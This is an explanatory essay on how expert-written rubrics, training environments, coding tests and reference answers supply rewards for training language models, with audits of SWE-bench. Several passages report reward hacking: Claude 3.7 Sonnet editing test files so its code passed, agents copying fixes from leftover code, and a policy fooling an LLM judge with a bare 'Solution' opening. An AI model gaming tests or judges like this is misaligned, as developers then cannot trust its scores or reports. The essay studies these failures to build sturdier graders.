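Rubrics are also spreading into fields that already have programmed checks. Scale Labs' *Papers* page lists *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, from January 2026, which uses rubrics to verify the work of software-engineering agents. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work on maths in which rubrics penalise spurious reasoning that an answer key would accept. It also reports that combining answer keys for closed questions with rubrics for open ones gave better results than either alone.

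Companies still pay clinicians to write tests, as opposed to training data. Scale Labs' *Blog* describes DistressBench, an October 2026 test that uses 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm written by clinicians, with rubrics by licensed clinicians. This division of labour is sensible because a mistake in one training rubric affects one question among thousands, but a mistake in the test can hide a fault in the whole policy.

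Every method described so far turns the rubric into a score, which a policy can learn to exploit. A developer can instead use the rubric as a hint. Yang and colleagues cite work in which rubrics guide a policy's exploration, helping it produce good answers that it would rarely find without them. Another approach, rubric-guided self-distillation, resembles the way Wu and Raghunathan trained their verifier, but it uses a rubric in place of the reference solution. Only the teacher copy of the model receives the rubric, and training moves the student copy's word-by-word predictions towards the teacher's.

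No judge scores the answer, so the student can't learn to inflate its score. The student also gets a signal at every word, even on questions where all its attempts would have earned the same reward. On the bicarbonate question, the teacher is given the criterion that the first dose should be about 150 mEq, so it will assign that number a high probability at the point where the answer states the dose. The student may learn to make a cautious partial correction, or it may just memorise 150. If the model can't meet a doctor's criterion even when given it, the teacher can't teach the student to meet it.

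## Expert-built tasks with programmed tests

A programmed test scores an output without a judge model, so a policy gains nothing by writing in a style that judge models score highly. But even these "verifiable" tasks depend on human labels, and for professional work, someone who knows the job usually has to write the test.

### Simulated workplaces

A model that learns office work by trial and error needs a *training environment* to practise in. This consists of the actions the model can take, such as clicking buttons or running code, and the files and software that respond to them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for the research organisation Epoch AI, give several examples. One is a copy of Excel in which the model has to build a pivot table of revenue by region. Another is a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, where it has to find the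 five-year growth rates of a list of companies.

Each task has a prompt and a grader. The spreadsheet grader compares the model's table with a reference solution, and the terminal grader checks the growth rates against the correct values. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, so most of the ongoing work is writing tasks and graders.

Software engineers build the environment. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that contractors from the relevant profession design tasks, write expected solutions and specify the reward, which may be a strict program or a rubric. For a task about a tax return, for example, an accountant decides what to ask, what the right answer is and how a grader should recognise it.

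Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good environment. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the fix online, or find it in a later version of the code that the engineers forgot to remove. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the test file so that its code would pass. Graders therefore go through many revisions before they are safe to train against.

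The tasks also have to match the model's ability, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. When a model never succeeds, the task may be too hard or the grader may be broken. Another person can find out which by solving the task without seeing the answer.

### One support task, from expert to reward

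Surge AI, a company that sells training data, published an unusually complete example, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). It simulates the customer-support office of a fictional online shop for computer parts. The office has more than 2,500 linked records, including customers, orders and warranty policies, and 23 tools for searching and changing them.

One task is to find every November order of a certain product. GPT-5.2 ran a search, got ten orders going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. The tool could return at most ten orders per search, so the model should have searched again.

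A task like this becomes a reward in five steps:

1. An expert writes the request and a list of criteria, each a factual claim that a grader can check.
2. The policy makes 16 attempts, each in its own copy of the office, so that changes made in one attempt don't affect the others.
3. A judge model reads the final response from each attempt and decides which criteria it meets.
4. The reward is the share of criteria met.
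5. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the policy.

Suppose the expert writes five criteria. Twelve attempts stop at the first ten orders and meet three of the criteria, for a reward of 0.6. Four attempts retrieve every order and meet all five, for a reward of 1.0. The advantages are the same as for a maths question that a quarter of the attempts get right. Partial credit doesn't help the incomplete lists here, because GRPO only compares attempts with one another.

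In this example, a judge has to apply the expert's criteria, so the problems with medical rubrics could recur. Mehta and colleagues argue that narrow, factual criteria leave the judge little to interpret. That is plausible for a list of orders, but less so for the tone of a reply to an angry customer. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks so that developers can measure how accurate such judges are.

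Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, on 1,000 of these tasks. On 150 others, the share of attempts that met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The model also improved on three outside benchmarks. Surge, which ran the study, sells environments. The 150 test tasks came from the same simulated shop as the training tasks, so the main result measures improvement on new tasks in a setting the model had trained in.

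### Reusing programmers' tests

For code, AI developers can often reuse tests written for another purpose. Programmers who fix a bug in an open-source project usually submit the fix as a *pull request*, a proposed change for the project's maintainers to review, and often include tests that show the fix works.

Kourabi and Patel describe how the builders of SWE-rebench turned pull requests into tasks automatically. The builders started with 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 projects. They kept those that had fixed a well-described problem and included tests, and had a language model write the installation instructions. A program then ran the tests on the code before and after the human fix. A task was valid only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing that had worked before stopped working. That left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the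 original pull requests. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects.

Nobody had to commission labels for these tasks, but they contain a lot of human work. A programmer found each bug, worked out a fix and wrote a test for it. The programmer wrote the test to check that particular fix, but there may be dozens of other correct ones. Running the tests before and after the human fix shows that they accept one correct solution, but not that they accept the others or reject solutions that only look correct.

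### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Most environment companies keep their work private, so the best public evidence on faulty tests comes from benchmarks built in a similar way. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, but not the tests. It passes if its solution passes the tests for the fix and doesn't break the project's older tests.

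OpenAI knew that some of the tests were unfair. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faults had survived this review. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported similar faults in SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement.

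| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged as suspect |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | Five engineers per task; separately, AI agents and a researcher |
| Faulty tasks | At least 59.4% of those reviewed, or about 82 | 249 according to the engineers, 200 according to the agents and researcher |
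| Share of all tasks | At least 16% | 34% or 27%; OpenAI's estimate is about 30% |

The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, not all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely. The other 362 tasks can't have tests that reject every correct solution, since o3 consistently passed them, but they could still have tests that are too lenient, which this selection would miss. For SWE-bench Pro, the 30% is a share of all 731 public tasks, but reviewers examined only the tasks that a filter had flagged, so the figure would be higher if the filter missed any faulty ones.

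The most common fault in SWE-bench Verified was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution, which affected 35.5% of the audited tasks. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails immediately.

Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy came from a pull request that fixed three problems in one function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often made the requested fix but still failed.

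If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass fairly, the highest fair score on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9% by then, which may explain why progress had slowed. But some models passed tasks that should have been close to impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't require. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web software the task came from. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for some tasks.

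Such tests would harm training in two ways. If every attempt at the pylint task uses a function name other than `get_annotation`, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If one attempt happens to use that name, training rewards it over equally good solutions, so the policy learns to guess or remember names. Rad and colleagues show that learning goes in the right direction whenever a verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but a test suite can meet that condition on average while rejecting almost every right answer to one task.

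SWE-bench Pro also had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers called this the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents and researcher did so in 4.1%. These lenient tests probably contributed to high scores. Leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

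OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch. It explains the faults by noting that programmers write the tests in a pull request to validate one change, often after long discussions with colleagues that the task description leaves out. The same explanation applies to training tasks. The audits don't measure how common such faults are in training sets. Most training tasks probably get less scrutiny than benchmarks, but a laboratory can also drop a training task when the results look odd. The audits do show that three expert reviewers per task were not enough to make tests fair, even in programming, where checks are supposed to be easy.

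### The trade in expert data

Writing tasks and graders has become a large business. Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in the year after September 2025. Their interviewees mostly priced tasks at $200 to $2,000, with rare cases at $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

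These prices can be compared with the cost of the computing each task uses. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, where a token is a word or part of one. At $15 per million tokens, a task uses $480 of computing per training run, or $2,400 if the laboratory uses it in five runs. They conclude that saving money on tasks is a false economy. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments. Their calculation also uses the retail price of a leading model in 2025, which was probably well above what a laboratory pays for its own computing.

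The industry's size is hard to establish because most of the figures come from the companies or from outside estimates. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook valued the industry at $17 billion or more, according to Gold's February 2026 CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. Kourabi and Patel estimate Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test models, told CNN that it was paying out more than $1 million a day and its annualised revenue had passed $500 million.

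In November, Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and claimed that its network included more than five million paid experts. Nine months earlier, CNN had reported that tens of thousands of experts were working with Mercor, so the larger number probably includes people who have signed up but done little or no work.

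One of them, Gold writes, is Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions based on cases from her career, sometimes as a patient and sometimes as a doctor. She then grades its answers against a rubric that she and other doctors agreed on, and rewrites anything unsafe or alarmist. Mercor has had less success with comedy. It hired writers from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics, and found that people disagree too much about what is funny.

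Despite this spending, public tests cover only a small part of the work people do. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 work tasks. A language model matched each question to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. The benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5%, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Coverage is best in computing and mathematics, with 29 of 36 occupations, and much lower among healthcare practitioners, with 12 of 89. The benchmarks cover lawyers' work well but barely cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks.

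Mercor calls these results provisional and says a list of only 29 benchmarks must understate coverage. It also left out benchmarks that leading models have already mastered. Mercor sells evaluations, so it benefits if readers see gaps in coverage. The map doesn't include the private tasks that laboratories train on, which may cover many more occupations.

### Millidge's comparison with expert systems

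Some observers see laboratories' need for so much expert data as evidence about their models. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) thinks better data accounts for most of the progress that extra computing can't explain, which is commonly attributed to better algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model with nearly the same design as Llama 2 from 2023. It performs far better, he argues, mainly because its developers trained it on large amounts of material resembling the tasks used to test models.

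Millidge compares this with the era of expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Experts now supply examples of their reasoning instead of rules, and developers train models to imitate those examples. He reasons that a model that needs this much help with every skill lacks the general ability to learn that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. Covering all human skills this way would be slow and very expensive, and he doubts that it would lead suddenly to superintelligence. The argument made him expect AGI somewhat later than before.

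He admits that he has no detailed evidence and could be wrong. He suggests training a 2022 model design and a 2025 one on data from each of those years, with the same amount of computing. This would show how much of the progress came from data, but not whether models are poor general learners, since a good learner would also do better with good teaching material.

The comparison with expert systems fits demonstrations better than environments. In an expert system, the specialist's rule determines what the program does. In the simulated support office, the expert specifies what a good result contains, and the policy has to find a way to produce it, possibly one the expert never thought of. But the expert still has to anticipate each kind of task, and this similarity to expert systems matters most for Millidge's conclusion.

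In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little reason to spend money teaching them Excel beforehand, and if they won't, AGI is not close. One reply is that laboratories only need to automate AI research, and the automated researchers will then work out how to build better learners. Patel finds this implausible, and adds that an automated AI researcher wouldn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint slides. He concludes that the laboratories are teaching that skill because they expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

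### Replies to Millidge and Patel

One reply is that progress from data is still progress. In an explainer, Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, through better algorithms or better data, and concedes that "algorithmic progress" is probably the wrong name. On this view, a company could automate much of the economy without ever building a humanlike learner if it kept finding valuable skills its models lack, buying tasks that teach those skills and adding the tasks to the next training run. This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to have little effect, but it doesn't answer Millidge's claim about AGI, which concerns how models learn rather than how useful they become.

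Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes that claim more directly. In an interview published by Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says that Anthropic doesn't build environments to cover every skill. He compares them with the text used to train early language models. OpenAI's GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and didn't generalise well to other text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had taught it, such as roughly estimate the next price in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects similar generalisation as reinforcement learning spreads from competition maths to code and then to many other tasks.

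The analogy is reasonable, but it leaves out the work needed to cover a broad range of tasks. The web already existed when OpenAI collected text for GPT-2, whereas somebody has to build most tasks for reinforcement learning. Chetan Rane, who is in charge of environments at Scale AI, which sells such tasks, is less confident about generalisation than Amodei. He says in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations". Both men have a commercial interest in their answers, because generalisation would make Amodei's models worth more and Rane's environments worth less.

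Laboratories may also buy expert data because it is cheap. Every new employee has to learn Excel, but a laboratory can teach it to a model once and copy the result for every customer. Even if a model could learn on the job, its users would save time if it already had the skill, so the purchases don't show that the model couldn't have learned without the data. A $1 billion budget for environments is also small beside the $19 billion that Barber and Denain cite as OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026.

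Mehta and colleagues used 1,000 training tasks for one support office. Covering all 18,797 work tasks on the Department of Labor's list, with 1,000 training tasks each at $1,000 apiece, would cost roughly $19 billion, about as much as OpenAI's projected research computing for the year. The largest companies could afford this over a few years. The estimate is too high in one respect, because many of the work tasks are physical and wouldn't suit a simulated office. But it leaves out the cost of the environments, and 1,000 training tasks may not be enough, since GLM 4.6 still failed nearly two-thirds of the test tasks after training on that many.

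The price could also fall if models take over the work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes how AI agents produced thousands of environments by planning simulated workplaces, filling them with files and databases, and writing tasks to suit them. The report warns that a rubric can be consistent without capturing whether the model has done the job. OpenAI needed several engineers per task to find this kind of mistake.

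Dwarkesh Patel objects that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one employer, though he accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel replies that it would not be worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. Foody also says in Mercor's announcement that models lack knowledge of how each company does its work, but he presents this as a market for Mercor.

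If Patel is right, the $19 billion would pay for general versions of each skill, and every employer would still have more teaching to do. If Amodei is right, each new skill should need fewer expert tasks than the last, and a model should eventually learn to read a laboratory's slides from a few examples. Total spending by AI developers could rise in either case, so it can't be used to tell which view is right. The number of tasks needed to bring a model to a given standard in an unfamiliar job would be better evidence, especially if developers tracked it across generations of models.

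## Comparing with a human-written answer

The experts who design tasks for training environments usually write an expected answer too. Exam boards, textbook authors and users of question-and-answer websites have written such answers for decades, at no cost to AI developers. A verifier given one of these answers only has to check whether an output agrees with what a person wrote, rather than judge whether the output is good.

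### Verifiers that compare two answers

A program can compare the policy's answer with the human-written one when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, but it often fails on anything else. Suppose the question is how much work it takes to push a 1 kg box one metre against friction. The reference answer is "4.9 J" and the policy writes "4.9 N·m". A joule is a newton-metre, so the policy is right, but a standard maths-checking program marks it wrong. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *General-Reasoner*, trained a small language model to compare the answers instead.

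The researchers began with about 5 million questions and instructions from sites such as StackExchange, and used the original pages to find those with a human-written answer. Language models picked out questions with short, checkable answers, and the researchers removed maths below university level so that it wouldn't dominate. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then tried each question eight times. The researchers dropped questions it always got right as too easy, and questions it always got wrong as probably faulty. About 230,000 remained, in fields including physics, chemistry, finance and the humanities. Dropping the questions Gemini always got wrong must also have removed some sound ones that were too hard for it, where a human answer would have added most.

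The verifier, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, reasons briefly, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. People supplied the reference answers, but the verifier learned to judge equivalence from Gemini's verdicts.

Training against this verifier raised Qwen2.5-7B from 47.7% to 58.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas. The gains ranged from 17 points in chemistry to just under 7 in law. Only part of the improvement is due to the verifier itself. Out of 50,000 answers that Gemini considered correct, it accepted 78.7%, while the maths-checking program accepted only 22.2%. Yet when Ma and colleagues trained a smaller policy for 120 steps with each, it rose from 51.6% to 60.1% with the verifier and to 58.1% with the program. Rad and colleagues' theory of noisy verifiers would predict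 something like this, because rejecting right answers mostly slows learning. The gap might have widened with more training, since the policy trained with the program had stopped improving by about step 60.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used longer and messier answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (2025), describes the data, which consist of 773,000 school maths questions and 638,000 university exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including law, psychology and civil engineering. The exam questions were originally multiple choice, but the researchers removed the options so that the policy had to write the answer itself. Only 60% of the maths answers and 45% of the exam answers were single numbers or expressions that a rule could match fairly easily.

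Their verifier has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times its size. The reward is the probability the verifier assigns to the verdict "correct", so an answer can get partial credit. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against this verifier beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6%. With rule-based rewards, results could get worse as the researchers added more free-form questions from many fields.

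In the earlier version, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both taught the verifier and marked the final tests, which could inflate the scores as GPT-4o mini did in the rubric experiments. Su and colleagues checked Qwen's marks against GPT-4o's and found almost perfect agreement, but two language models can share a weakness.

### Why comparing is easier than judging

Su and colleagues argue that checking a response without a reference is as hard as finding its first mistake. Doing that reliably takes about as much understanding of the subject as solving the problem. A verifier that has a reference mostly needs to recognise when two expressions mean the same thing.

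*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on 1,000 questions in maths, logic and general reasoning. Each question has one right and one wrong response, so guessing would score 50%. At least two people checked every label.

| Judge | Accuracy with the reference answer | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
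| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.1% |

The 4-billion-parameter judge with the human-written answer did much better than the 235-billion-parameter judge without it. One small verifier can cover both law and chemistry because the answer already contains most of the knowledge the verifier would otherwise need.

### Where comparison goes wrong

Verifiers still make basic mistakes. Yan and colleagues found that models often rejected a right answer because it listed several values in a different order from the reference or left an algebraic expression unsimplified. They also assembled a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. No model they tested judged more than 73% of these correctly. Since 70.9% of the responses are wrong, a verifier that rejected everything would have scored about as well as the best model.

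A separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*, shows which kinds of mistakes each type of verifier makes. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 3,989 difficult questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology and had a reasoning model answer them at length. In one test, each verifier read the complete response and had to give its verdict almost immediately. The last column below follows from the other two and the share of correct responses, about 45%.

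| Verifier | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C, trained to compare answers | 91.0% | 84.8% | about 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model | 83.5% | 93.7% | about 25% |

The specialised verifier is stricter and, on average, gives the better training signal. It accepts right answers more often than wrong ones by about 81 percentage points, versus 69 for the general model. But it is weak in maths, where it accepted only 54.1% of right answers, compared with 94.5% in chemistry. A policy trained against it would therefore get no credit for almost half of its correct maths answers.

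These error rates describe ordinary attempts at a question, but a policy in training can learn to produce much stranger outputs. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only a short opening such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, again Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently gave these outputs a positive reward. Some other judges also accepted such outputs, even when given the reference answer, and symbols that aren't words could be accepted too.

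Having the judge reason before its verdict, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not solve the problem. But when the researchers fine-tuned models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on data augmented to counter the trick, the resulting judges, called Master Reward Models, resisted it far better. They also recommend using mid-sized judges and leaving the question out of the judge's prompt where possible. The retraining covers a kind of output that somebody had already noticed. Neither version of VerifyBench would have revealed the problem, since both consist of genuine attempts. Yan and colleagues list reward hacking among the things their benchmark can't detect.

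### The policy's own probability as the reward

A developer can also compute a reward without the judge. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called VeriFree, which derives the reward from the reference answer and the policy alone.

The policy first writes some reasoning, z, and then an answer, y. An ordinary verifier would give it 1 if y matches the reference answer y* and 0 otherwise. Suppose that only one string counts as right. After a given piece of reasoning, the average reward is the sum over all possible answers of each answer's probability times its reward. Every term is zero except the one for y*, so

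average reward = P(y* | question, z)

VeriFree cuts the policy's output off where the reasoning ends, appends the human answer, and measures the probability the policy assigns to it, so there is no need to generate an answer and check it. If the reasoning makes the right answer 72% likely, a perfect verifier would return 1 for 72% of sampled answers and 0 for the rest. VeriFree returns 0.72 every time, which has the same average and less noise.

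Each VeriFree update makes reasoning with an above-average reward more likely. It also raises the probability of the human answer given the reasoning, in proportion to the reward. This weighting keeps the policy from learning to write answers that contradict its reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the right answer is 6, an unweighted update would teach the policy to argue for 7 and then write 6. VeriFree barely raises the probability of 6 in that case because the reward is close to zero.

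*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea with two changes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unlikely token can bring it close to zero. RLPR uses the average of the tokens' probabilities instead. To reward only the improvement that the reasoning brings, it then subtracts the score that the human answer gets without reasoning, and sets any negative result to zero.

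In the friction question, treat "4.9" and "J" as one token each. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| What the policy writes first | P("4.9") | P("J") | VeriFree reward (product) | Average | RLPR reward (average − 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.70 | – | 0.40 | – |
| Correct working in joules | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Correct working in newton-metres | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
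| Working that forgets the friction coefficient | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

Without the subtraction, the wrong working in the last row would earn nearly half as much as the right one, just because it makes an answer in joules more likely. The subtraction also means that a stock opening like "Let's solve this problem step by step" should earn almost nothing, since it barely changes the probability of 4.9.

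The newton-metres row shows the problem with accepting only one wording. The physics is correct, but VeriFree gives it an eighth of the reward it gives the version in joules. If these three attempts formed a group, both methods would score the newton-metres answer below average, and training would make the policy less likely to produce it. A verifier that treated the two units as equivalent would avoid this. In practice the harm may be small for short answers. When Zhou and colleagues gave a small model several equivalent forms of each maths answer, its results improved only slightly.

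The restriction to short answers is harder to avoid with a product than with an average. VeriFree's developers kept only questions from Ma and colleagues' collection whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, and trained on the roughly 61,000 that remained after further filtering. Yu and colleagues kept longer answers. When they replaced their average with a product, the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

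Both methods work about as well as a separate verifier. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree took an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for the same model trained against Ma and colleagues' verifier. The RLPR researchers compared several methods across seven benchmarks, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.9% |
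| VeriFree | 49.4% |
| Ma and colleagues' verifier | 52.0% |
| Rule-based checking | 52.6% |
| RLPR | 53.6% |

Each team reports that its own method scores highest. VeriFree beats the trained verifier in one paper and loses to it in the other, so the ranking means little. Every method scores at least eight points above the starting model, while the methods differ from one another by about four. Having answers to compare with seems to matter more than how the comparison is done.

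Yu and colleagues also had people mark sampled responses to 50 maths questions and 50 general ones, and calculated how often each reward ranked a right response above a wrong one. On the general questions, rule-based checking did so 61% of the time and the trained verifier 69%. Their probability reward was at least 20% better than the verifier, even when it came from a model with half a billion parameters. The test is small, but the result fits the idea that a language model already contains most of what it takes to recognise a match.

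### How much a pass or fail can teach

The methods so far reduce each human answer to one number per attempt. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and less if the result was predictable. A policy that succeeds a quarter of the time gets 0.81 bits per attempt on average, and one that succeeds 1% of the time gets 0.08. The responses in Li and colleagues' benchmark averaged 4,553 tokens. At that length, a policy that succeeds 1% of the time would write about 56,000 tokens for each bit it received.

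The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimated that moving from text prediction to this kind of reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. A model can learn from every token of a written solution, even when all its own attempts fail.

Much of the information in a text concerns its wording, so more information isn't always more useful. In the earlier version of Su and colleagues' paper, fine-tuning a model directly on the reference answers raised its score on the university questions from 15.0% to 23.1%. Reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward did only slightly better, at 24.2%. In school maths, fine-tuning reached only 45.7%, compared with 57.2% for reinforcement learning. This is plausibly because a model can learn a fact of law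 from the answer alone, but can't learn how to solve a maths problem that way.

### Learning to pass for the expert

Reinforcement learning can use more of a human-written answer than its conclusion. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover a reward that an expert's observed behaviour would nearly maximise. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies this idea to questions with expert answers by training two models, a policy and a critic, against each other. The policy reasons and writes an answer. The critic learns to tell the policy's answers from the expert's, while the policy learns to write answers that the critic can't distinguish from the expert's. Both models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and nobody has to build a verifier for the task.

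*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the objective of a related method, adversarial distillation, which in outline is

gap = average score of expert answers − average score of the policy's answers

The scoring model is trained to widen the gap between its average scores for expert answers and for the policy's answers, while the policy is trained to close it. If expert answers average 0.8 and the policy's average 0.3, the gap is 0.5, and the policy improves its reward by doing whatever the scoring model associates with experts. This method also adds a reward from an ordinary outcome verifier, whereas *Escaping the Verifier* is meant for cases where there isn't one.

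Because the critic keeps learning, a trick that works on it should stop working once the critic has trained on enough examples. This is an advantage over a fixed judge that rewards "Solution" for thousands of steps. But like Meta's rubric writer, the critic may learn differences unrelated to quality, and it can't take the policy beyond the expert's level.

### Turning expert solutions into lessons

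In *Didactic to Constructive*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) start from the problem that fine-tuning a reasoning model directly on expert human solutions can make it much worse. People write solutions for other people and skip steps that a reader can fill in. "Solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" is enough for a student, but a model needs the calculation. Human solutions also leave out the false starts and corrections that a reasoning model relies on.

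Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL) first expands each expert solution into reasoning that the model might have written itself. It uses two copies of the model, only one of which has the expert's solution in its prompt. The copy without the solution proposes each token. If the other copy assigns that token a high enough probability, the token is kept; otherwise, the other copy generates a replacement. The result mostly follows the model's usual way of reasoning, with corrections where that would lead away from the expert's solution.

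The expanded text has a flaw of its own. A model that knows what the next line should say is tempted to jump to it without a proper derivation. DAIL therefore uses a third copy, which sees only the expert's intermediate results and so tends to take exactly these jumps. Training moves the model's predictions towards those of the copy with the full solution and away from those of the copy with only the results:

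loss = KL(model, full solution) − γ × KL(model, results only)

KL is the divergence introduced earlier, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how hard to push away from the shortcuts.

The researchers made two training sets, both small because expert solutions can cost $1,000 or more each. One has 417 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 32 attempts, so a pass/fail reward is nearly useless on them. The other has 669 olympiad proof problems, for which no pass/fail reward is available. Its solutions are by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team, and the researchers used it to train the reasoning model Qwen3-8B.

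Ordinary reinforcement learning on the 417 problems worsened the model's results on harder tests, while DAIL improved them. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, the conference version of the paper, reports gains of up to 31% in pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is right. The trained models also needed about half as many tokens to reach the same performance, and they improved on science questions that weren't in the training data.

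Part of the gain in pass@128 is useful only with a verifier, because a user who gets one right answer in 128 has to know which one it is. On the hardest tests, the models got only about 5% of problems right on the first attempt. The tests also used problems with final answers, even for the model trained on proofs, so they don't show whether it learned to write better proofs.

### Needing an answer that already exists

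All of these methods require that somebody has already answered the question correctly. If the reference answer is wrong, the policy loses reward for being right, which will happen more often as policies become more capable than the people who wrote the answers.

Reference answers also work best when there is roughly one right answer. Both versions of VerifyBench consist of questions with a definite answer, and Yan and colleagues deliberately left out proofs and open-ended questions. Suppose a doctor's half-page patient summary is 400 tokens long and the policy gives each token a probability of 80%, which is generous. The product of those probabilities is about 10⁻³⁹, so VeriFree would have no usable signal. RLPR averages the probabilities, so its score would still be 0.8, but it would fall if the policy had sensibly put the penicillin allergy first and the doctor had put it last. A judge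 comparing the two summaries could allow for a different order, but it would have to decide which of the doctor's choices mattered, and the reference answer was supposed to replace that kind of unaided judgement.

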